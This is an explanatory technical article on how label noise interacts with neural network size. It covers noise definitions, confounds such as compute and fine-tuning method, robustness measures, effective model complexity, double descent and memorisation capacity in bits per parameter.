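# Confounds in comparing label-noise robustness across model sizes

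## Noisy labels, model size and how robustness is measured

Researchers disagree on whether larger neural networks are more or less robust than smaller ones to wrong labels in their training data. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) found that larger image classifiers lost accuracy more slowly as the share of wrong labels rose. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) found that an intermediate size does best under enough noise.

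Other results are mixed, sometimes within one paper. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) found that larger networks were needed to reach the best accuracy on noisy versions of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It found no relation between size and accuracy with random labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports that larger networks generalise better on arithmetic tasks even under heavy noise, provided the training settings suit them. *FNBench* (2025) covers federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by exchanging updates. It found that a 50-layer image network did worse than the 18-layer and 34-layer versions when the devices could communicate only a limited number of times.

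Besides size, the networks in these experiments differ in how long they were trained and on how much data. The experimenters also did not all define noise, size and robustness in the same way.

### How labels go wrong

A classifier learns from examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph, with a label naming its class. The label noise rate, η, is the fraction of training examples with a wrong label. Errors occur when crowdworkers hurry or when a program takes labels from web searches. Nobody knows the exact η of such a dataset, so experimenters usually start with carefully checked labels and corrupt a chosen share of them.

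Symmetric noise replaces correct labels with labels drawn uniformly from the other classes. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) describes a common version in which each example has probability p of being mislabelled this way, and the labels are drawn once, before training. This matters because the network couldn't memorise wrong labels that changed with each pass through the data.

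Some papers draw the replacement from all classes, the correct one included. If there are K classes and the experimenter relabels a fraction ρ of the examples this way, the true noise rate is only

η = ρ(K − 1)/K.

If noisy labels are drawn uniformly from all classes, including the correct one, "50% noise" means 45% wrong labels with ten classes and 25% with two. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) relabelled every image in MNIST and trained the same network with the correct class either included in the draw or excluded from it. Test accuracy was 10.1%, which is chance, when the correct class was included. It fell to 0.5%, far below chance, when the correct class was excluded, because each label then ruled out one class for its image and the network learned from that.

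Asymmetric noise mostly replaces correct labels with those of easily confused classes. In the simplest form, pair-flip noise, every mislabelled example of class y gets the label y + 1. Experimenters keep the noise rate below one half so that the correct label stays the most common one within each class. Conclusions about model size can depend on the type of noise. At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, Xue and colleagues found that the widest networks did worse under asymmetric noise but not under symmetric noise. In the MNIST experiments of Rolnick and colleagues, however, skewing the wrong labels towards confusable classes made little difference until the most common wrong label was almost as likely as the correct one. Real-world noise consists of mistakes from human labelling or web searches. Xue and colleagues tested a set of car photographs with this kind of noise as well as datasets with artificial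 noise.

Experimenters also choose whether wrong labels replace correct ones or are added to them. Replacement is the usual method, and it leaves fewer correct labels as η rises. Rolnick and colleagues instead kept every correctly labelled example and added up to 100 randomly labelled ones for each. At 100, only 11 labels in 101 were right, an η of 0.89, and a small convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy on MNIST. This result doesn't show tolerance of 89% noise in the usual sense, because replacement at the same rate would have removed most of the correct labels.

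### Size, training length and compute

The parameters of a network are the adjustable numbers, mostly connection weights, that training sets. Training changes them in small steps, each based on a batch of B examples. An epoch is one pass over all n training examples, so E epochs take about E·n/B steps. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations. In a plain fully connected network with P parameters, each weight costs one multiplication and one addition per example when the network makes its prediction, and about twice as much again when training works out the correction. That gives roughly

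C ≈ 6 · P · n · E.

The network in Baygorrea and Gomes, for example, has two hidden layers of 512 units and 669,706 parameters. It was trained for 200 epochs on 60,000 images in batches of 256, which comes to 47,000 steps and about 4.8 × 10¹³ operations. Doubling both hidden layers to 1,024 units would raise the parameter count 2.8 times, to 1,863,690. Training the wider network for 200 epochs would also take 2.8 times the compute, so the original compute would be enough for only 72 epochs. On a fixed dataset, an experimenter can therefore give all sizes the same number of epochs (an epoch-matched comparison) or the same compute (a compute-matched one), but not both.

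Parameter count is a blunt measure of size because a network can grow in several ways. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Xue and colleagues use density to mean the fraction of weights that training can change, with the rest masked out at random from the start. Nakkiran and colleagues varied only width. Rolnick and colleagues changed the type of architecture along with its size. On MNIST, they moved from a single-layer perceptron through deeper networks to a convolutional one, and on CIFAR-10, from convolutional networks of four and six layers to a 101-layer residual network.

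Width, depth and density may affect robustness differently. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, trained language models on text containing random tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted the runs that failed. Quadrupling the width of a ten-layer model, which increased its size from 542 million to 3.4 billion parameters, changed the failure rate little. Going from 5 layers to 35 at a fixed width made failures far more frequent, even though it covered a smaller range of sizes, from 1.1 to 2.5 billion parameters. The result may not carry over to classifiers, because random tokens are different from wrong class labels. The deep models may also have had a less suitable learning rate (the size of each training step), because the team transferred the rate between models with a method whose theory covers width. Still,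 no run on clean text failed at any size.

In the image classifiers of Xue and colleagues, the best width grew as density (the share of weights that are trainable) fell, and wide networks with very low density had the lowest test loss. Two networks with the same number of trainable parameters can therefore have different test losses under the same label noise.

### The usual order of learning

Networks usually learn the pattern in the correct labels before they memorise the wrong ones. Arpit and colleagues described this in 2017 as learning simple patterns first. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, called the first phase early learning and tracked it in a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network at first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later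 switched to predicting the wrong labels.

Baygorrea and Gomes tracked, epoch by epoch, how a network trained on MNIST with 40% wrong labels first learned the correct classes and then memorized the wrong labels. After five epochs, it gave the correct class for 95.7% of the mislabelled images and the assigned wrong label for at most 3%. It reproduced a tenth of the wrong labels by epoch 12, half by epoch 20 and nine tenths by about epoch 45. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images peaked at 96.5% around epoch 5 and had dropped to 65.9% by epoch 200.

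The reason lies in how each example pulls on the parameters. Under cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, the strength of the pull is proportional to the gap between the probability that the model gives a class and the label. Take two classes and an untrained model that gives each a probability of one half. Every example then pulls with the same strength, 1/2. The correct labels pull towards the true pattern with total weight (1 − η)/2 and the wrong ones pull away with η/2, which leaves

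(1 − η)/2 − η/2 = (1 − 2η)/2

in the right direction. At η = 0.2 that is 60% of the pull of clean data, so learning is slower but heads the right way. Once the model gives the true class a probability near 1, the correctly labelled examples have almost no gap left and stop pulling, while the gap on each wrongly labelled example is close to its maximum. From then on the wrong labels dominate. Liu and colleagues proved that both phases occur even in a linear classifier, given enough dimensions. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) derives two similar stages for a two-layer convolutional network.

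Language models can also learn the correct pattern before they memorise wrong labels. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on four-digit sums, 5% of which had wrong answers. By step 4,000, the model produced the correct leading digit for nearly all the sums that had wrong answers in the training data. It began to memorise those wrong answers only after step 5,000.

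Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, but there are exceptions. Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock face), using the whole training set in every step, and accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones. They saw the same inversion on MNIST under full-batch training, so the arithmetic task is unlikely to be the cause. Du and colleagues cite grokking, in which a network fits its training set long before it generalises, as another counterexample.

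The order also does not determine how much harm memorising does. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks of several kinds and sizes to tell cats from dogs, with randomly labelled cars making up a fifth of the training images. Small or shallow networks got worse at classifying cats and dogs late in training. The larger, deeper ones reached their lowest test error after they had fitted every random label. In a related pattern called double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again as model size or training time increases.

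### Confounds and mediators

A confound is something that varies along with the factor under study and independently affects the outcome. For example, schoolchildren with bigger feet read better, because older children have both bigger feet and more years of schooling. Anyone who compared reading scores by shoe size without accounting for age would wrongly conclude that bigger feet improve reading.

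*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained pretrained language models of different sizes further on partly wrong labels. The experimenters updated every weight of the smallest model, GPT-2 (124 million parameters). For Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion), they used QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added low-rank matrices. The paper cites earlier work that found this kind of training generally more robust to label noise than full training. If Llama-2 loses less accuracy than GPT-2, the cause could therefore be its size or its training method. The experimenters noticed this and also trained GPT-2 with added matrices on one of their three tasks.

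A mediator is something that size changes and that in turn affects the outcome. Speed of fitting is the main example. Arpit and colleagues found that networks with more hidden units needed fewer epochs to fit their training set, and that the effect was stronger when random noise replaced some of the images. At epoch 20, a larger network may therefore already be memorising while a smaller one is not. Size may also slow fitting, since *FNBench* suggests that its largest network did worse partly because large models are harder to train fully.

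Whether to remove the effect of a mediator depends on the question. A practitioner who can train for only 20 epochs wants to know which network is better after 20 epochs, so that comparison should include the effect of fitting speed. Testing whether large networks are more prone to memorise at the same stage of learning requires comparing networks at that stage. Neither comparison should include the effect of a confound, such as the switch from full training to QLoRA.

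### Outcome measures

Clean-test accuracy is accuracy on test examples with correct labels, whatever the model trained on. Test sets contain label errors too, which can distort this measure. A₀ is the clean-test accuracy of a model trained on clean labels, and A_η is that of the same model trained at noise rate η. The accuracy drop is A₀ − A_η, and the ratio of error rates is (1 − A_η)/(1 − A₀). The drop and the ratio can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

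| | Small model | Large model | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after clean training | 90% | 95% | Large |
| Accuracy after noisy training | 80% | 83% | Large |
| Accuracy drop | 10 points | 12 points | Small |
| Growth in error | 10% to 20% (2 times) | 5% to 17% (3.4 times) | Small |

On the same data, the large model is more robust if judged by final accuracy and less robust if judged by the drop in accuracy. Its lead after noisy training equals its lead after clean training minus the difference between the two models' drops, here 5 − 2 = 3 points. The two measures therefore disagree whenever the large model has the bigger drop but the difference between the drops is smaller than its lead after clean training. The error ratio is even stricter towards models that are accurate after clean training. To match the small model, whose error doubled, the large model's error could rise only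 from 5% to 10%, so it would need 90% accuracy after noisy training.

The same conflict appears in real data. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, replacing 40% of the answers in a question-answering set with random ones lowered GPT-2's score from 35.5 to 31.6 and Llama-2's from 85.7 to 73.9, on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct answer. Llama-2 still scored far higher but lost three times as many points. On sentiment classification, the larger model did better on every measure. At the same noise rate, GPT-2 fell from 91.3% to 75.5% and Llama-2 from 94.1% to 85.1%. Neither comparison is strong evidence about size, because the two models were trained with different methods. Llama-2's question-answering score was also 52.2 at 30% noise, well below its score at 40%, which looks more like an unstable run than an effect of noise.

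The drop and the ratio each compare two training runs, which have to match in everything except the labels. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports that an image classifier's accuracy rose slightly when half of its training labels were wrong, and attributes the rise to extra training compute in its experimental design. Without correcting for that compute, the accuracy drop would be negative.

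The memorised fraction is the share of wrongly labelled training examples for which the model outputs the wrong label it was given. For random labels, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot a counterpart, the share of images that the network has not yet fitted. The memorised fraction measures how far memorisation has gone, but it gives little indication of how much the noise has harmed test accuracy. After 200 epochs with symmetric noise at rates from 20% to 80%, the MNIST network of Baygorrea and Gomes had memorised between 96% and 98% of the wrong labels, while its clean-test accuracy ranged from 85.5% at 20% noise to 20.0% at 80% noise. Liu and Lu found that among networks large enough to fit every wrong label, the bigger ones still tended to generalise better.

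A memorised fraction also has a chance level, which asymmetric noise can raise. Under 40% pair-flip noise, Baygorrea and Gomes measured a memorised fraction of 21% after one epoch. A network that only confused neighbouring classes, regardless of whether an image was mislabelled, would have scored 19.4%, so this confusion accounts for nearly all of the measured value. The corrected value, (M − M_c)/(1 − M_c), where M is the memorised fraction and M_c its chance level, is about 2%.

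All of these measures assume that training succeeded. The rate of failed runs is the share of repeated runs, identical except for their random seed, in which training breaks down. Zhang and colleagues ran 20 seeds per setting and counted a run as failed if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats per token above its earlier minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps. Their 35-layer model failed in 15% of runs at a noise rate of only 5%. An experimenter who discards failed runs and averages the rest would miss these failures. The 15% estimate is rough, though, because it is based on three failures in 20 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%.

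Variation between seeds can change a ranking even when every run finishes. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning, where a reward score takes the place of a label, and deliberately corrupts the rewards. At a noise rate of 0.40, the smaller model initially had the higher best score, 0.804 against 0.769. Adding runs for the larger model raised its average best score to about 0.817 and reversed the order. The paper does not call either size more robust, because the smaller model's runs were not extended in the same way and the two sets of runs offered unequal chances to pick a high-scoring checkpoint.

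## Effective model complexity: how much data a training procedure can fit

A network can memorise wrong labels only if it has room for them and trains for long enough to use that room. Nakkiran and colleagues put a number on this. Their effective model complexity (EMC) is the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Let T be a procedure that takes a set S of n labelled examples and returns a classifier T(S). Let D be the distribution that the examples come from, and let Error_S be the share of examples in S on which the classifier disagrees with the given label. Then

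EMC_{D,ε}(T) = max { n : E_{S∼Dⁿ}[Error_S(T(S))] ≤ ε },

where E averages over random draws of n examples and ε is a small tolerated training error. The given labels count as right here, so a mislabelled photograph adds to the error until the network reproduces its wrong label.

EMC is defined for the whole training procedure T, not just for the architecture. T includes the network's width and depth, the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of epochs, any regularisation and any random alteration of the images. An 18-layer network trained for 10 epochs and the same network trained for 1,000 epochs are therefore different procedures, and the second usually has the larger EMC. EMC also depends on the data distribution D, which includes the labels, so the same procedure has different EMCs on clean and noisy data.

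Two older measures of complexity are the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way, and Rademacher complexity, which describes how well the family can fit random labels. Neither measure changes when an experimenter trains for longer or corrupts more labels. Nakkiran and colleagues found that both changes affect where test error peaks, so neither measure can locate the peak.

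Their hypothesis compares EMC with n, the number of training examples actually used. It predicts that when EMC is sufficiently smaller or sufficiently larger than n, any change to the procedure that raises EMC lowers test error. Around the interpolation threshold, where EMC and n are about equal, raising EMC may lower or raise test error. Widening a network and training it longer both raise EMC, so the hypothesis predicts double descent over epochs as well as over model size.

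Nakkiran and colleagues called the hypothesis informal. They said they had no formal definition of "sufficiently" smaller or larger and did not fully understand what determines the width of the critical interval. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If a larger network does worse, a defender can always claim it falls inside the interval, unless someone has measured the network's EMC and fixed the interval's limits beforehand.

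They also chose ε = 0.1 by rule of thumb, which is awkward when labels are noisy. At 10% noise, a classifier that reproduces every correct label and none of the wrong ones has a training error of exactly 0.1, so it would count as having fitted the data. At 20% noise, a network must reproduce at least half of the wrong labels to meet the same tolerance.

### The peak in test error as networks widen

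Nakkiran and colleagues tested the hypothesis by widening networks while keeping the rest of the training procedure fixed. They mainly used ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers in four stages of k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, and trained versions with k up to 64, the standard width. They trained each network for 4,000 epochs with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, at a constant learning rate of 0.0001. They randomly shifted and flipped the images and used no explicit regularisation. They added symmetric label noise at rates of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20% on CIFAR-10 and 0, 10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

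On clean CIFAR-10, test error fell with width, levelled off around the interpolation threshold and then fell again. Adding label noise turned the plateau into a peak, which grew and moved towards wider networks as the noise rate rose. On CIFAR-100, the peak appeared without added noise. OpenAI, where one of the team worked, said in a summary that the peak is smaller and easy to miss on clean data.

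The peak also appears in runs shorter than 4,000 epochs, so it does not depend on training an image classifier for longer than most people would. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports the same rightward shift for five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with 0, 10 and 20% noise. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) covers ResNet18s of 16 widths trained for 400 epochs at the same noise rates, and splits their test error into two parts. The first is the error that remains when a separate decoder reads the class from the network's internal representation of the image, and the second is the disagreement between that decoder and the network's own output. Only the disagreement peaked near the threshold, which suggests that networks of the critical width represent the images reasonably well but make mistakes in turning the representation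 into an answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the peak does not require label noise. They imagine wrong labels produced by a fixed rule that is far too complicated for the network to learn. An ideal classifier could learn the rule and undo it, so strictly speaking the labels would contain no noise. But the network would still have to memorise them one by one, and the peak would look the same. On this account, the peak depends on how hard the labels are for that kind of network, which is consistent with the peak on clean CIFAR-100. Two studies with the same noise rate and the same networks can therefore find the peak at different widths because one dataset is harder than the other.

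### Why noise raises the peak and moves it

Linear regression is simple enough to show why the peak rises. Take n examples with p random Gaussian features each and labels that contain noise of variance σ². Fit them by least squares, and when p exceeds n and many solutions fit exactly, choose the one with the smallest coefficients. The noise then adds to the expected test error

σ² · p/(n − p − 1) if p < n − 1, and σ² · n/(p − n − 1) if p > n + 1.

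With 100 examples, the added error is about σ² at 50 features, 10σ² at 90 and 98σ² at 98. Past the threshold of 100 features, it falls to 11σ² at 110, σ² at 200 and 0.11σ² at 1,000. When p is close to n, there is only about one way to match every label, and it requires extreme coefficients. With many more features, a solution can fit the noise by adjusting all the coefficients slightly. The added error is proportional to σ², so noisier labels make the peak higher.

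The peak in linear regression stays at p = n however noisy the labels are, because a linear model needs n parameters to match n arbitrary numbers. In neural networks, the peak moves as label noise changes. A network that has learned what a cat looks like gets most correctly labelled cats right without using more capacity, but it has to store each wrong label separately. More noise therefore lowers the EMC of every network in the family, and it takes a wider network to bring EMC back up to n.

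Nakkiran and colleagues proposed, as an intuition, that a deep network at the threshold is like the linear model in that effectively only one setting of its parameters fits the data. In their account, forcing that setting to fit wrong labels ruins the overall pattern, whereas a larger network has many settings that fit, and training finds one that fits the wrong labels without much damage. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) still describes the cause as not well understood in full generality.

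Averaging experiments support the intuition. If the damage depends on accidents of the particular run, several networks should make different mistakes, and combining them should remove many of those mistakes. Nakkiran and colleagues combined the predictions of five ResNet18s by vote at 15% label noise, and this helped most near the threshold. However, each network had its own random draw of wrong labels, so the vote also cancelled some of the label noise. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* reports that averaging eight networks sampled by a noisy version of gradient descent greatly reduced the peak at 20% noise.

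In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) located the threshold for a four-stage convolutional network. They trained it at every base width from 1 to 64 on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, for 4,000 epochs with three seeds per width. They left out augmentation, weight decay and batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's outputs) so these would not confound the effect of width. The narrowest networks fitted mostly correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones. Training error reached zero at width 15, and test error peaked nearby.

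Now compare widths 15 and 20. At 20% noise, the network of width 15 is at the peak and the wider one is past it, so the wider one should do better. If an experimenter adds enough noise to move the peak to width 20 and keeps the training the same, the first network is now narrower than the peak width and may well have the lower test error. A researcher who tested only one noise level could therefore conclude either that size protects against noise or the opposite, depending on the level chosen.

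The peak does not explain every case in which a larger network does worse. Under enough noise, the widest networks of Xue and colleagues did worse than intermediate ones. If the widest networks were well past the threshold, this result contradicts the hypothesis, which predicts that extra capacity helps there. The peak also does not always occur exactly at the threshold. When Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet18s with augmented images, test error peaked before the networks were wide enough to fit every label. They suspected that the widths they tested were too far apart for the two points to line up.

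### Measuring EMC

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured EMC directly. They trained a network on a small random sample. Each time it reached 100% training accuracy, they started again from new random parameters with a new, larger sample. When it failed, they tried three more seeds in case the first run had been unlucky. The network's EMC was the size of the largest sample it fitted completely. Relaxing the requirement from 100% to 98% accuracy made no significant difference.

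A network can fail to fit a sample because it has no room or because training stopped too soon. To rule out the second cause, the team checked that each run had reached a minimum of the training loss:

- The gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the loss, had to be close to zero. The team set the cutoff by hand for each type of network.
- The average loss had to have stopped falling for ten epochs in a row.
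- The loss could not curve downwards in any direction, since that would mean a saddle point, from which further descent is possible. In practice, no eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, could be below −0.01.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and batch size for each set-up. Their measure is narrower than the effective model complexity (EMC) that Nakkiran and colleagues defined in 2019. Under the 2019 definition, a short training run lowers EMC, as it should, because the run is part of the training procedure. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues deliberately removed that effect to measure how much a network can fit when training time is not a limit. A large network that can fit a lot of data by their measure may still have a small EMC under the 2019 definition in a study that stops training after 20 epochs.

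Most of their experiments used 20 million synthetic images in ten classes, because ordinary datasets are too small to reach the limit of what a large network can fit. The number of images a network could fit rose roughly in proportion to its parameter count, but was often far below it. Networks fitted significantly fewer images with random labels than with correct ones. Convolutional networks could fit more correctly labelled images than they had parameters, but multilayer perceptrons, whose design ignores which pixels are neighbours, could not. The team tested only labels that were all correct or all random, but the number of images fitted with 20% noise should fall somewhere in between.

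When the team merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, correct labels became easier to fit but random labels became harder. They attribute the latter to the network having to assign the same label to many dissimilar images when there are few classes. The difficulty of fitting labels with 40% noise can therefore differ between a two-class problem and a hundred-class problem.

Architecture changed EMC at a fixed parameter count. Convolutional networks fitted more images per parameter than vision transformers or perceptrons, even with random labels, so their advantage does not come only from generalising well. Adding layers raised EMC more per parameter than widening existing ones. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch, fitted more correctly labelled images than gradient descent on the full dataset, and about as many as Shampoo, a more elaborate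 optimiser. With random labels, SGD lost its advantage over full-batch gradient descent. An optimiser that fits more clean data may therefore not fit more wrong labels.

A larger percentage increase in EMC from random to correct labels predicted a smaller drop in performance from training images to new ones, with correlations of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for perceptrons. For label noise, this increase is arguably more informative than either EMC alone, since it describes how much more readily a network fits the true pattern than arbitrary labels. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues warn that they tried many factors at only a few settings each, so the finding may not hold for other architectures or training recipes.

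### Counting bits instead of parameters

Another way to estimate how large a network must be is to ask how much information the wrong labels contain. Suppose a network already knows the true class of every image. To reproduce the given labels as well, it has to store which images are mislabelled and what each wrong label is. With K classes and symmetric noise, this takes an average of

h(η) = −(1 − η) log₂(1 − η) − η log₂(η/(K − 1))

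bits per example. For η = 0.2 and K = 10, it comes to 0.72 bits for whether the label is wrong plus 0.2 × 3.17 = 0.63 bits for which wrong class it names, or about 1.36 bits. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 then need some 68,000 bits.

Converting bits into parameters requires knowing how many bits a parameter can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this for GPT-2-style language models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They trained the models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contains 11 bits and each sequence 704. Because the data has no patterns, a model can predict it only by memorising it. They calculated the number of memorised bits by subtracting the bits needed to encode the dataset using the trained model from the dataset's total. As the datasets grew,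 this number levelled off in proportion to model size, at about 3.64 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

At 3.64 bits per parameter, about 19,000 parameters would hold the 68,000 bits of label noise. The table repeats the calculation for other noise rates. Its last column gives the number of labels that would fit in 68,000 bits.

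| Noise rate on CIFAR-10 | Bits per label | Bits for 50,000 labels | Parameters at 3.64 bits each | Labels that 68,000 bits can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 | 39,000 | 11,000 | 86,000 |
| 20% | 1.36 | 68,000 | 19,000 | 50,000 |
| 40% | 2.24 | 112,000 | 31,000 | 30,000 |
| 90% (labels carry no information) | 3.32 | 166,000 | 46,000 | 20,000 |

Real image networks need far more parameters than this estimate to fit the noise. The convolutional network of Gamba and colleagues has 378w² + 122w + 10 parameters at base width w, which is about 87,000 at the threshold width of 15, more than four times the estimate. Their ResNet18s first fitted all the labels at width 18, with roughly 0.9 million parameters, nearly fifty times the estimate. Both families were trained on the same 50,000 images with the same noise rate.

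Part of the gap arises because the calculation assumes an idealised network that is given the true classes. A real network has to use some of its parameters to learn them, and has to memorise the correctly labelled images that it would otherwise get wrong. The ResNets also trained on shifted and flipped images, so they had to fit each wrong label to many versions of the same photograph. Nakkiran and colleagues found that this kind of augmentation moves the threshold of convolutional networks to larger widths.

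The constant is uncertain as well. Morris and colleagues call it a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data. Their estimates for individual models at 16-bit precision ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter, and doubling the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Other experiments gave much lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of transformers trained on random data. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports 1.0 for an image classifier that memorised synthetic data and 1.7 for a model of time series. The amount stored also depends on repetition. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a measurement of 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times.

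Applying any of these constants to an image classifier with noisy labels is therefore only illustrative. At 0.78 bits per parameter, storing the 68,000 bits would take about 86,000 parameters, almost exactly the size of the convolutional network at its threshold. The match is a coincidence, since a network that used all its parameters this way would have none left to recognise images. No single constant could fit both this network and the ResNets.

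The tenfold difference between the two image families does not depend on any constant, and it shows why parameter count is a poor measure of capacity. A ResNet18 of width 13 has about 460,000 parameters, five times as many as the convolutional network at width 15. Yet under the training settings of Gamba and colleagues, the convolutional network fits every wrong label and the ResNet does not. A plot of test error against parameter count for both families together could show almost any relation between size and robustness, depending on the widths included.

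Within one model family, counting bits gives a rough estimate of how far label noise moves the peak. If storage per parameter stayed the same, a noise rate of about 45% would move the convolutional network's threshold from width 15 to width 20. At that noise rate, the ranking of the two networks compared earlier might reverse.

Morris and colleagues also connected their ceiling to double descent. They varied the amount of data rather than the size of the model, but test loss again peaked where data matched capacity. It worsened as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved once the dataset exceeded it.

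### The two-axes objection

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that double descent in simpler models has little to do with the interpolation threshold. They re-examined the experiments with decision trees, boosting and linear regression that made the phenomenon famous. They argue that in each case the original experimenters added parameters one way up to the threshold and a different way beyond it.

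The clearest case is the decision tree, which sorts examples into leaves and predicts the average label in each leaf. Adding leaves adds parameters, but only until each leaf contains examples with a single label. To add more parameters, the original experimenters averaged the predictions of several full-grown trees and counted the parameters of all of them. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Test error followed an ordinary curve with at most one dip as they added leaves to a fixed number of trees, and adding trees with a fixed number of leaves only lowered it. The peak appeared where the original experimenters had switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

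Curth and colleagues proved that linear regression can grow in two ways. Up to n features, where n is the number of training examples, each new feature adds a fitted coefficient. Past n, the minimum-norm exact solution is equivalent to fitting n coefficients to n combinations of the features, which the method chooses without using the labels. Further features improve those combinations but add no fitted coefficients. By varying the number of fitted coefficients and extra features in different orders, Curth and colleagues produced peaks in test error in several places, including at models that did not fit their training data exactly.

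They then replaced the raw parameter count with an effective one. All these models predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels. If ŝ(x) is the list of weights for an input x, the effective number of parameters on a set of m inputs is

p = (n/m) · Σ ‖ŝ(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over the m inputs. A method that averages the k nearest training labels has p = n/k, so averaging over more labels means fewer effective parameters. On test inputs, this number stopped growing at the switch and then fell. Plotted against it, test error returned to the single U of the textbooks.

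Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, but Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) extended the measure to them in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*. They approximated training as a sum of many small linear updates, which let them write a network's prediction as a weighted sum of training labels plus a term from its random starting point. They applied this to networks with one hidden layer, trained to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As width grew past the threshold, the effective number of parameters kept rising on training images but fell on test images. Wider networks thus averaged over more labels when classifying a new image, which would dilute the influence of any wrong label.

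Half of the objection carries over to neural networks, since raw parameter count overstates the complexity of what a wide network has learned, at least for small networks trained with squared loss. The other half has less support, because widening a network adds parameters in the same way on both sides of the threshold. Jeffares and colleagues also did not identify a second axis or move the peak by changing the order in which a network grows. In the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, changes that moved the threshold, such as more noise or augmented images, also moved the peak, as one would expect if the peak in networks depends on fitting the data.

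Some researchers also disagree about which measure of complexity to use instead. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains double descent through effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. It argues that this number rises up to the threshold and then falls in both linear models and neural networks. Curth and colleagues had objected that an earlier measure of this kind, based on the curvature of the training loss, does not fall past the threshold in linear regression.

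In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out that the peak generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, which they attribute to regularisation, including early stopping. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise found that the peak often disappears when training stops at the best moment, because the network then never fits all its labels. The peak is therefore mainly a concern for studies that train on a fixed noisy dataset until the network has memorised it, as many label-noise experiments do.

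### What EMC leaves out

Two procedures with the same EMC can differ in their robustness to wrong labels. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues compared ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameter settings where the loss stays low under small changes. Sharpness-aware minimisation improved generalisation but left EMC unchanged, even when the labels were random. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, reduced EMC. Correspondingly, stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger networks in Liu and Lu's arithmetic experiments.

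EMC also doesn't measure where memorised labels cause errors. Gamba and colleagues altered each training image slightly, in steps, and recorded how the network's predictions changed. At the threshold, the loss rose sharply as the image changed, especially around mislabelled images. The widest networks confidently predicted the given label over a broad neighbourhood of each image, whether the label was right or wrong. This improves predictions for new images that resemble correctly labelled ones, but worsens them for images that resemble mislabelled ones. With 20% symmetric noise, the correctly labelled images were in the majority everywhere, and test error fell.

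When 80% of the labels in 20 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 classes were corrupted and the rest left alone, test error on the untouched classes still showed double descent, but the second descent disappeared on the corrupted classes. Each network had a single effective model complexity (EMC) for the whole dataset, yet extra width past the interpolation threshold helped with only some classes. This level of corruption is extreme, and milder asymmetric noise might have a smaller effect.

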